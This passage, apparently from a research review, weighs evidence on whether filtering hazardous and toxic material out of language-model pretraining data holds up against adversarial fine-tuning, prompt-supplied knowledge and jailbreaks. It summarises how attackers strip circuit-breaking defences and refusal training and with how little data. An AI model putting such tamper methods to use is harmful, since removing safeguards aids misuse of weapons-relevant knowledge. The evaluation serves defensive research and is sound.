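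The researchers suspect that the other half is mostly test-taking skill, since the robust version still lets a model compare the options. This is plausible, but some of it could be real knowledge that got past the filter or that the model worked out from general biology. They ruled out the possibility that the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. Additional training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered for biology, raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each and left the gap between them in place.

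I would trust the direction of these results more than their size. The unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance on the cloze version, so it had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. The 24,453 papers behind the filter's word list also include the ones that the test questions came from, which may have made the filter better at lowering scores on this test than at removing the subject in general.

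### Further training on the missing subject

The main attack was adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers trained each finished model on the same 24,453 papers, going through them twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 305 million tokens. These papers are close to ideal study material for the test, so the attack was demanding in that respect.

EleutherAI reports that all the models improved, but the filtered models remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. It counts a model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered baseline after the attack, and distinguishes this from being "tamper-robust". It does not expect filtering to hold against unlimited amounts of good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little data.

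Stephen Casper made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford press release, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is hard to reconcile with the rising scores, which show that the filtered models could still learn, though they had less knowledge to build on.

For comparison, the researchers applied two post-training defences to the unfiltered model. The first is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when the target subject comes up. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's internal activity during training so that the defence holds up under interference. O'Brien and colleagues chose these because earlier work had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant method. They left out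 another well-known method, TAR, because it is expensive and delicate, and because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model.

Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, with scores returning to the unfiltered level. It failed even when the fine-tuning data was ordinary Wikipedia text, so someone adapting such a model for an innocent purpose could remove the safeguard by accident. The same Wikipedia training had no effect on the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores, because there was no hidden knowledge to uncover. This may be the most convincing result in the paper, because it distinguishes a model that doesn't know something from one that merely fails to show it.

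Filtering did less well against attackers who manipulate the model's internal activity directly instead of retraining it. Under this kind of attack, it held up worse than circuit breaking with latent adversarial training on the multiple-choice questions, but better on the cloze version.

### Where "10 times" comes from

The Report's claim that filtering prevents adversarial fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" has no unit. The paper's own claim, an improvement of more than an order of magnitude, is most naturally a ratio of training steps:

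steps in the attack on the filtered models ÷ steps that undo post-training defences.

The ratio's top number is 10,000 steps. For the bottom number, O'Brien and colleagues write in their abstract that existing methods struggle to withstand more than a few dozen steps, and in their introduction that attackers can undo them within several hundred steps or fewer. Taking these as 50 and 500 steps gives ratios of 200 and 20, so "more than ten" is a cautious summary.

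The lower number is the point at which a defence failed, while the higher one is where the researchers stopped, so the filtered models might have held out for longer. A defence counts as failed when the model returns to the level of a model with no defence, so a filtered model passes even while it is learning the subject. The ratio would be much smaller if passing required the model to learn nothing.

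The earlier defences also come from papers that used different models, data and attacks, and the researchers themselves say such attacks are difficult to compare. Their attack used more steps and more examples than any of the related work they list. This is to their credit, but it also means that the large number partly reflects how long they ran the attack.

The ratio doesn't measure how many attackers would succeed, and it is a poor guide to the resources they would need. The full 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the 15,600 chip-hours needed to train the model, so an attacker who already has the papers could easily manage it. For real weapons knowledge, collecting suitable documents may be a much bigger obstacle than computing, but the experiment doesn't measure how hard that is, because its attackers started with a collection that experts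 had already put together.

In August 2025, about six months before similar wording appeared in the Report, the University of Oxford described the method as "over ten times more effective than prior state-of-the-art methods". This phrase omits the unit of comparison, which is fine-tuning steps. More accurately, filtered models stayed below the unfiltered baseline through at least ten times as many fine-tuning steps as it takes to undo earlier defences.

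### Did filtering damage anything else?

The researchers used four standard tests to check for side effects. MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense about everyday situations, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak Filter | Strong Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.92% | 44.82% | 43.21% |
| PIQA | 76.44% | 76.88% | 75.73% |
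| LAMBADA | 47.08% | 54.05% | 47.29% |
| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.78% | 55.90% |
| Average | 56.05% | 57.88% | 55.53% |

Nearly all of the Weak Filter's apparent gain comes from LAMBADA. Without that test, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model and 59.2% for the Weak Filter. Removing virology is unlikely to make a model seven points better at finishing passages, and LAMBADA scores also vary by several points among the filtered models. The most likely explanations are chance and the changed mixture of annealing data. The Strong Filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU could also be partly chance.

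Interpretations of these scores differ. O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", and UK AISI has used the phrase "without side effects". The Report, citing the same paper, warns that filtering may also affect beneficial capabilities.

The paper's wording is defensible for the Weak Filter but a bit generous to the Strong Filter, for which EleutherAI itself mentions slight regressions on MMLU. The wording also covers only "unrelated" capabilities. A filter is most likely to damage related ones, and for these the experiment can't support a claim of no side effects. When the researchers checked harmless biology separately, they used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions but left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. This is a reasonable choice if the aim is to keep harmless and hazardous knowledge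 apart, but it means that nobody checked whether the filtered models were still useful to a virologist.

The fall in WMDP-Bio scores from 53% to about 40% is both the benefit of filtering and its most obvious side effect. The benchmark consists of harmless knowledge, so a model that scores lower on it is also less useful to a student or vaccine researcher who needs those facts.

UK AISI's phrase omits "observed" and "unrelated", so it claims more than the evidence supports. EleutherAI's download page for the models, *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, has a similar problem in stating that filtering "doesn't sacrifice general performance". The Report's warning could be more specific, but it best matches the paper's limitations section, where the researchers caution that removing so much data may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect.

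Still, the word list removed more than 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, and measured general performance barely changed. EleutherAI was surprised and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems a fair conclusion for a developer who doesn't need the model to know much biology.

### When the prompt contains the missing information

To test whether a filtered model can use information it never learned, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers. Each model took both a "closed-book" version of the test, with only the questions, and an "open-book" version, with the abstract containing the answer included alongside each question.

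The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test. When given the abstract, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI suggests that the remaining difference may arise because a model performs best when it can combine information in the prompt with knowledge learned in training.

This result supports the worry that a web search can supply what a filter removed. But the test was easy, because it was equivalent to a search that always finds exactly the right page. In real work, a model would have to find several sources, notice which ones are wrong and combine the rest. A small base model would probably do that badly, though a much more capable model might do it well. The result therefore suggests that search weakens filtering, but doesn't show by how much.

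In a footnote to the original paper, the researchers played down the problem. They argued that if the information is easy to find by searching, the model offers limited extra help, because a person could do the same search without it. This argument has some merit, since someone who only wants to read a paper doesn't need a language model.

O'Brien (2026) no longer finds the argument convincing, and in a post from autumn 2026 attributes the footnote to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. The post draws a comparison with programming, where O'Brien knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An assistant can be useful even to someone who has access to the information or already knows it. This criticism of the footnote seems right to me, and it applies to filtering more widely, because a filter removes facts but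 leaves most of a model's ability to plan, read and solve problems.

O'Brien also worries that the paper gave a "too rosy" picture of filtering. It showed what filtering can do, but in hindsight O'Brien thinks it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the relevant data or supply it in the prompt. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models become more capable. The paper did report the weakness to both kinds of attack, and its measurements have not changed. But this lead author's judgement of what they mean in practice is considerably gloomier than the abstract, which calls data curation "a promising layer of defense".

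The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could train a filtered model and give it access to a biology database only when it is working for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. Legitimate users would then lose less from filtering. This depends on the company controlling what goes into the prompt, so it doesn't help with open-weight models.

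### Combining filtering with other defences

Filtering is weak when the prompt contains the answer to a biology question. A model with circuit breaking tends to fail even then, because circuit breaking reacts to the subject of the information rather than its source. "Deep Ignorance" therefore also applied circuit breaking to filtered models.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both together |
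|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Better than no defence | Better than filtering | Resists |
| Manipulating internal activity | Better on cloze questions | Better on multiple choice, with latent adversarial training | Better than either alone |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Stays below the unfiltered model | Soon returns to the unfiltered level | Like filtering, perhaps slightly better |
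| Answer supplied in the prompt | Nearly as high as the unfiltered model | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Combining filtering with circuit breaking does better overall than either defence alone, which is a good argument for defence in depth while the developer controls the model. The last row matters most for open-weight models, because an attacker with a private copy can fine-tune away the circuit breaking and then supply the filtered information in the prompt.

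The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with obvious nonsense, and mixed the results into the annealing data. The models then learned the real material slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but their scores on other tests often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess. They found no convincing evidence that adding the false papers worked better than filtering alone.

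### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering was much less effective in models from *Safety Pretraining*, the study that filtered web text for toxic and harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, to see whether they would comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

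Their explanation is that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to obey. The same idea probably underlies the Report's distinction between complex and simple harms. It is still a hypothesis, because the two experiments differ in model size, filter and type of test as well as in subject, and the researchers warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to large ones.

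The same caution applies to their main result. All the evidence on tamper resistance comes from 6.9-billion-parameter models, one area of biology and a test of facts. A better attack might also extract more than the ones tested did. When O'Brien announced the study online, one reader objected that a more capable model could reconstruct the missing knowledge with the same reasoning skills that make it useful for other tasks. The *Deep Ignorance* models were too weak to test this objection seriously. The researchers asked for larger filtered models and for measurements of how the effect of filtering changes with scale, which would show whether it fades as models get better at reasoning.

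## Other experiments on what filtering prevents

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This combines the claim that filtering limits knowledge better than behaviour with the claim that broad filters work better than narrow ones. The first has a fair amount of support, though nearly all from small models. Hardly anyone has tested the second directly, and some broad filters have achieved very little.

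### Weapons knowledge at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a wider range than EleutherAI and its partners, who filtered biology. They pretrained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents.

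On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered one 33.7%. Guessing gives 25%, so the researchers expressed the drop as a share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

"A third" and "2.9 percentage points" describe the same result, but "a third" on its own makes the effect sound much larger. The difference is probably real, since the stated error on each score is only 0.4 points. However, the unfiltered model had barely any knowledge of the subject, so filtering had little to remove.

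At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss from filtering in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. The chemistry and biology result is the most useful, because a weapons filter that was too broad would damage those subjects first.

The team also tried six ways of scoring documents and compared five of them, all except a simple search for listed names, on synthetic test documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers tried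 it as a second check after the small model. The model they pretrained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data, the opposite of what the filter was meant to do. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. They ended up using the small model alone.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, which they left to future work. Their experiment supports the claim that filtering can reduce a model's knowledge of a broad domain, but it provides no evidence about tamper resistance.

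### How much filtering did for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of training and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, to research biology questions with a web browser and to solve hacking exercises. The resulting model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it scored a single point higher. It matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

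OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, reusing CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues made one comparison to isolate the effect of this filtering and found no effect. They took o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and trained it to stop refusing, as they had done with gpt-oss. They expected o4-mini to beat gpt-oss on biology, but it didn't.

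On this evidence, none of the reassuring result can be credited to filtering. The reassurance came from comparing gpt-oss with models that already existed.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the study as a case in which filtering was ineffective, and suggests that the method may be sensitive to how developers implement it. "Ineffective" slightly overstates the result. Halving the biology data is very different from removing a subject, because a model that would have been trained on a thousand documents about a topic is still trained on five hundred. The two models also differ in other ways, and if o4-mini's data went through the same CBRN filters, the comparison would not measure the effect of those filters.

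The attack was also a poor test of tamper resistance. The web browser could supply facts that the filter had removed, and the researchers did not try training the model on the removed documents, which they acknowledge might have made it more capable. More hopefully, they suggest that an attacker may not gain much from extra pretraining on biology if halving the amount made no visible difference. That may be right, but it would also mean that cutting the data was of little use.

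### Removing words instead of documents

Small models know almost nothing about weapons, so researchers with modest budgets need a stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two kinds of filter. One removes whole documents. The other removes only the medical tokens, by putting a placeholder where they stood, so an article about indoor farming can keep its account of growing lettuce and lose a line about food poisoning. (In a milder version the model still sees the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them.)

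The researchers measured the effect as a "compute slowdown". They took each filtered model's loss on medical text, which is a measure of how badly it predicts that text, and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering only slightly reduced their ability in biology. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

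The 7,000-fold slowdown describes a model that nobody has tampered with. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared how much data this took with how much it took to undo RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much data as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

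That second number matters because the Report's claim that filtering works "10 times more effectively" than later defences is based on document filtering. Most of that advantage disappeared when a different laboratory tested filtering on a different subject and against a different defence.

Other researchers have tried keeping all the training data and confining a subject to a reserved set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared this method with two filters on a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Confining biology gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and retaining other knowledge than either filter. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules. A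 developer who wants one model with virology for trusted laboratories and another without it would normally have to pretrain twice, but the modular method approximates both from a single run.

### How quickly fine-tuning closes the gap

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), published in November 2026, independently compared these methods, again with medicine as the stand-in and with models of up to about a billion parameters. Its aggressive document filter removed a fifth of the training text. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their own method, suppression, which adjusts the model every 50 steps of pretraining to make it *worse* at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents.

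The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, an attacker needed to make each model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

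Token filtering again beat document filtering, but only by a factor of about two at the largest model size. In Rathi and Radford's figures, the factor is nearly nine at 1.8 billion parameters. The difference in model size may explain some of this gap. The settings may also contribute, since Glarou and Jaggi tuned the token filter to match the general performance of their own method.

Suppression did 20 times as well as the document filter, with only slightly more damage to biology. But when the researchers continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model ended up level with the token-filtered one.

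The top row is surprising because a document-filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after only 100,000 tokens, the length of a few dozen research papers at most. EleutherAI's filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens. The two experiments measured recovery differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, which require knowing the facts. The contrast shows how much a claim about tamper resistance depends on the test. Even the best result in the table, about two million tokens, is roughly 0.01% of that model's pretraining data.

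### Whether larger models change the result

In these experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models before any tampering widens as the models grow. How the amount of text an attacker needs to close that gap changes with model size depends on the method. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, it rose somewhat for token filtering and steeply for suppression. For document filtering, it fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the models and their pretraining data became about nine times larger. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining.

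They also raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then starts to fail. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few search results. Their models are much too small to show this, and they ask for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

Research on a different kind of filter provides some indirect evidence for the worry. Developers usually discard most web text because it is badly written or repetitive. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared five such quality filters with no filter at all, on a sample of 670 million tokens of web text. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. When the researchers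 added documents with their words shuffled at random, the larger models benefited from most of these mixtures too. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" next to "Paris", and a big enough model can use that.

Mohri and colleagues found that larger models are better at learning from scattered traces of a subject. A weapons filter depends on the model not learning from such traces, so a filter that works at one billion parameters may need to be stricter at a hundred billion, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. They studied junk data rather than hazardous material, so their results don't show that a weapons filter would fail.

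### Toxic text and harmful requests

*Safety Pretraining* provides the most direct test of how filtering by itself affects behaviour. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then trained every model in the same way to refuse harmful requests, after which the models refused nearly all of them. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, as a customer with no harmful intent might, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded.

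| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of mildly unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse. All of the improvement came from text that the researchers added, such as history rewritten to explain why it is painful, or articles on why a scam hurts people. Also marking unsafe passages with a warning label during pretraining brought the figure down to about 8%. The researchers think filtering alone did not help because a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary factual writing, which could weaken a model in other ways. Five points is also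 not a large difference between models this small.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of filtering it out. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, with two models trained on each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

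| Correction after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The top row shows that, without any correction, the model trained on clean data was less toxic, although people often cite this study as evidence that filtering fails on behaviour. The model trained with toxic data became the less toxic one only after the researchers corrected the models, and with ordinary fine-tuning its advantage was tiny. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on some toxic language represents toxicity more distinctly, so a correction can target it without changing much else. The benefit of steering began to shrink above 10% toxic data.

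The reversal matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the steering, and without it the model trained on 4chan is more toxic than the clean one. Without steering, the 4chan model was also no harder to jailbreak. An automated attack succeeded 82% of the time, against 80% for the clean model. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but the steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

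Filtering out knowledge can cause the same kind of trouble with later training. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model learned this well, refusing medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned it badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a model can learn to refuse a missing subject just by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic writing is made of familiar words. But their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

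### A model trained on genomes

The developers of Evo 2, the model of genetic sequences that the Report cites, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 7-billion-parameter version actually lacked knowledge of these viruses.

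Fine-tuning on related viruses restored some of the missing ability in less than an hour on one chip. The model then predicted the sequences of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. Recovery was much harder when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, a group of related species. Long fine-tuning improved the model's predictions by about 20% in one family of viruses, but they were still worse than its predictions of the harmless sequences. In another family, it produced no significant improvement.

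They also asked Evo 2 to predict how mutations affect viruses. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, about the same as for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not exclude these viruses. More worryingly, the researchers could extract nearly as good predictions from Evo 2's internal activity without fine-tuning, and they found a signal for virulence there too. The model had apparently learned something relevant from the biological data that was not filtered out.

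These results give limited cause for alarm. A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and the unfiltered model that Evo 2 caught up with is also poor at the task. Wei and colleagues describe the abilities they recovered as limited and not readily exploitable, and do not conclude that filtering is useless. There was no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much the exclusion had reduced the model's abilities to begin with.

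The viruses of all eukaryotes are a large part of biology, so the study is a poor example of filtering a niche topic, although others have classed it as one. Its best evidence on how broad a filter should be is the contrast between species and genus. A model can fill a small gap in its training data by learning from closely related data, and a wider gap leaves less related data to learn from. This supports broad filters over narrow ones, but the evidence covers only two families of viruses in one model.

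### Why cyber capability is harder to filter

The Report's wording suggests that computer security, as a broad domain of technical knowledge, should be a good candidate for filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists information about cyber attacks, along with information about biological attacks, as knowledge that pretraining methods can effectively limit. The experiments it cites for data curation include EleutherAI's and *Safety Pretraining*, neither of which measured hacking skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is more cautious and leaves open whether filtering suits computer security, because offensive hacking and defensive security are so closely intertwined.

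Developers can fairly easily recognise articles that explain how to break into a particular system, but attacking software also takes general programming skill. An attacker has to read code, notice where it mishandles unexpected input, and write a program that exploits the mistake. A programmer fixing the same mistake does the first two, and often the third to confirm that the repair works. Models learn these skills from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports, which also make them useful to programmers. A filter strict enough to remove the skills would leave a model that could barely program, and a milder one would mostly remove the names of well-known attacks.

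Software also gives quick feedback. A model that can run programs can try an attack, use the error message to revise it, and try again. This can make up for some of the material filtered out of its training data. In biology, someone usually has to run a slow laboratory experiment to find out whether a model's idea works.

Wallace and colleagues' tests on gpt-oss give some support to the view that the model was not held back by a lack of information. They trained it on 264 hacking exercises, and its score on professional-level exercises barely changed. Web browsing, which had helped a great deal in biology, turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, none of which is specific to security. Because this was a 2025 model, its weaknesses are a poor guide to what current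 systems can do. But a model that improves in these respects will get better at both office work and hacking, and filtering out security texts would not prevent that.

This evidence doesn't prove that a cyber filter would be worthless. A developer might still want to remove working attack code or details of unpatched vulnerabilities, which could slow down an unskilled user. A lack of specialised knowledge may also start to limit models once they have the general skills. Comparing two otherwise matched models, one pretrained without security texts, would settle much of the question.

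### How far the broad-versus-narrow rule survives

The distinction between knowledge and behaviour is reasonably accurate, but filtering does change behaviour. Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic straight after pretraining. However, filtering doesn't make that behaviour easier to correct later, and refusals survived slightly less well in the one experiment that isolated its effect on them. Filtering knowledge has worked better in most of the language models that researchers have tested, though the effect ranged from three percentage points at Anthropic to leaving Rathi and Radford's models with almost no knowledge of medicine.

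The breadth of the filtered subject is a weaker guide to how well filtering works. The contrast between species and genus in Evo 2 supports it, but medicine is a very broad subject, and by one measure a few dozen papers' worth of text undid a document filter for it. In gpt-oss, a reduction across several biology datasets had no visible effect. Cyber capability is also broad, and filtering would probably work worse there than on many narrow subjects. Filtering can also succeed on a narrow target. The Report counts filters for nudity in the training data of image generators among the successes, and nudity is a much narrower target than biology.

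Across these cases, filtering seems to work when a capability depends on particular facts, those facts appear mainly in documents that a classifier can recognise, and the model can't work them out from the remaining data. A broad filter helps with the last condition because it also removes related material from which the model could infer the missing facts. It doesn't stop a model from learning a skill like programming, because the relevant material is spread through data that the developer wants to keep.

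This interpretation rests on studies that differ in model, subject, filter and test, and it could be wrong. A proper test would keep the model and the attack the same and vary only the breadth of the filter, for example by removing one virus, then a family of viruses, then all of virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* comes closest to this for text, with its weak and strict versions of a biology filter, but it studied a rival method and used only Wikipedia. Until someone runs that experiment on a larger model, a developer who reads the Report's sentence as advice to filter broadly should first ask whether the subject can be separated at all.

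## Errors, costs and bias in filtering large datasets

The February 2026 edition of the Report lists six obstacles to filtering, including its cost and the way harm depends on context. It cites eight studies in support. Seven date from 2021 or 2022, most are about toxic language, and none is about weapons. Filtering errors matter at least as much for a technical subject like virology as for toxic language. Cost matters much less than it did in 2021, and bias probably takes a different form, harming neighbouring fields of science more than social groups.

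### Cost

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) removed racist and nationalist text from 366 gigabytes of web pages. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to exclude. A language model then read the beginning of each page *d* and calculated how probable each statement *t* was as a continuation. They removed the page if log *p*(*t* | *d*) was above −4 for any statement, because a page that makes such a statement probable presumably expresses similar views.

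This takes a fairly capable model. The researchers used one with 1.5 billion parameters because versions with 128 million and 355 million did not reliably find the right pages. The filter was therefore at least four times as large as the models they then trained on the filtered text, which had at most 355 million parameters.

Developers now train much larger models, and filters have become smaller. EleutherAI and its partners needed less than 1% of their training compute for filtering. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier with 65 million parameters, which they had pretrained on educational web pages, recognised medical text better than a general-purpose one six times its size. The compute required is therefore a weak reason for a large developer not to filter. Labels could be a bigger problem, because the developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data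 with. Rathi and Radford labelled examples for their classifier using models far more capable than their own, and they point out that labelling models with such a lead become harder to find as models grow.

### Filtering errors

The Report's source for filtering errors, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), is about filtering a model's outputs rather than its training data. It describes a classifier trained to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. The test set had 100,033 examples, of which 2,447 involved an injury. Each version of the classifier missed only two or three of these, but rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples. A story generator can replace a rejected continuation by generating another, and readers rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. If a pretraining filter removed a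 quarter of the harmless data, the developer couldn't replace it as easily.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the target is rare. Suppose a dataset has *N* documents, *H* of them hazardous, and a filter catches a share *d* of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

hazardous documents left = *H* × (1 − *d*)

harmless documents lost = (*N* − *H*) × *f*.

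The table applies this at three thresholds to a dataset of 100 million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous. The dataset and the detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

| Threshold | Caught (*d*) | False alarms (*f*) | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost | Hazardous share of what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 99,990 | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 500 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
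| Low | 99% | 8% | 100 | 7,999,200 | 0.1% |

Harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so more than 99 of every 100 documents removed at the middle threshold are harmless, even though the filter seems accurate. Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about 600 more harmless documents for every additional hazardous one caught, and lowering it from middle to low removes about 17,500. A second classifier can restore some of the harmless documents, but it can't catch hazardous ones that the first filter missed.

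Ngo and colleagues had the same problem with real data. Eleven of their co-workers read samples of the pages and judged only 9.43% of those proposed for removal to be harmful. Another 5.86% discussed harmful views or argued against them, and 83.16% were harmless. Of the pages the filter would keep, 0.66% were harmful. If the proposed removals were the highest-scoring tenth of the pages, as the paper suggests, that 0.66% would amount to nearly 40% of all the harmful pages. The threshold they finally chose removed only 3.7% of the data, so it presumably left more harmful pages in.

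In the invented example, each miss is independent. A real filter is likely to miss related documents together, such as every document on an obscure technique that its designers didn't think of, so the 500 remaining documents could cover one part of the subject rather well. Glarou and Jaggi list missed subdomains and classifier quality among the things their medical experiments did not test.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier quality by randomly flipping the labels that decided which medical text to remove. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though each further increase mattered less. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text, because larger models still learned the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But the stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so this works best for a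 developer with plenty of spare computing power.

### Damage to data quality

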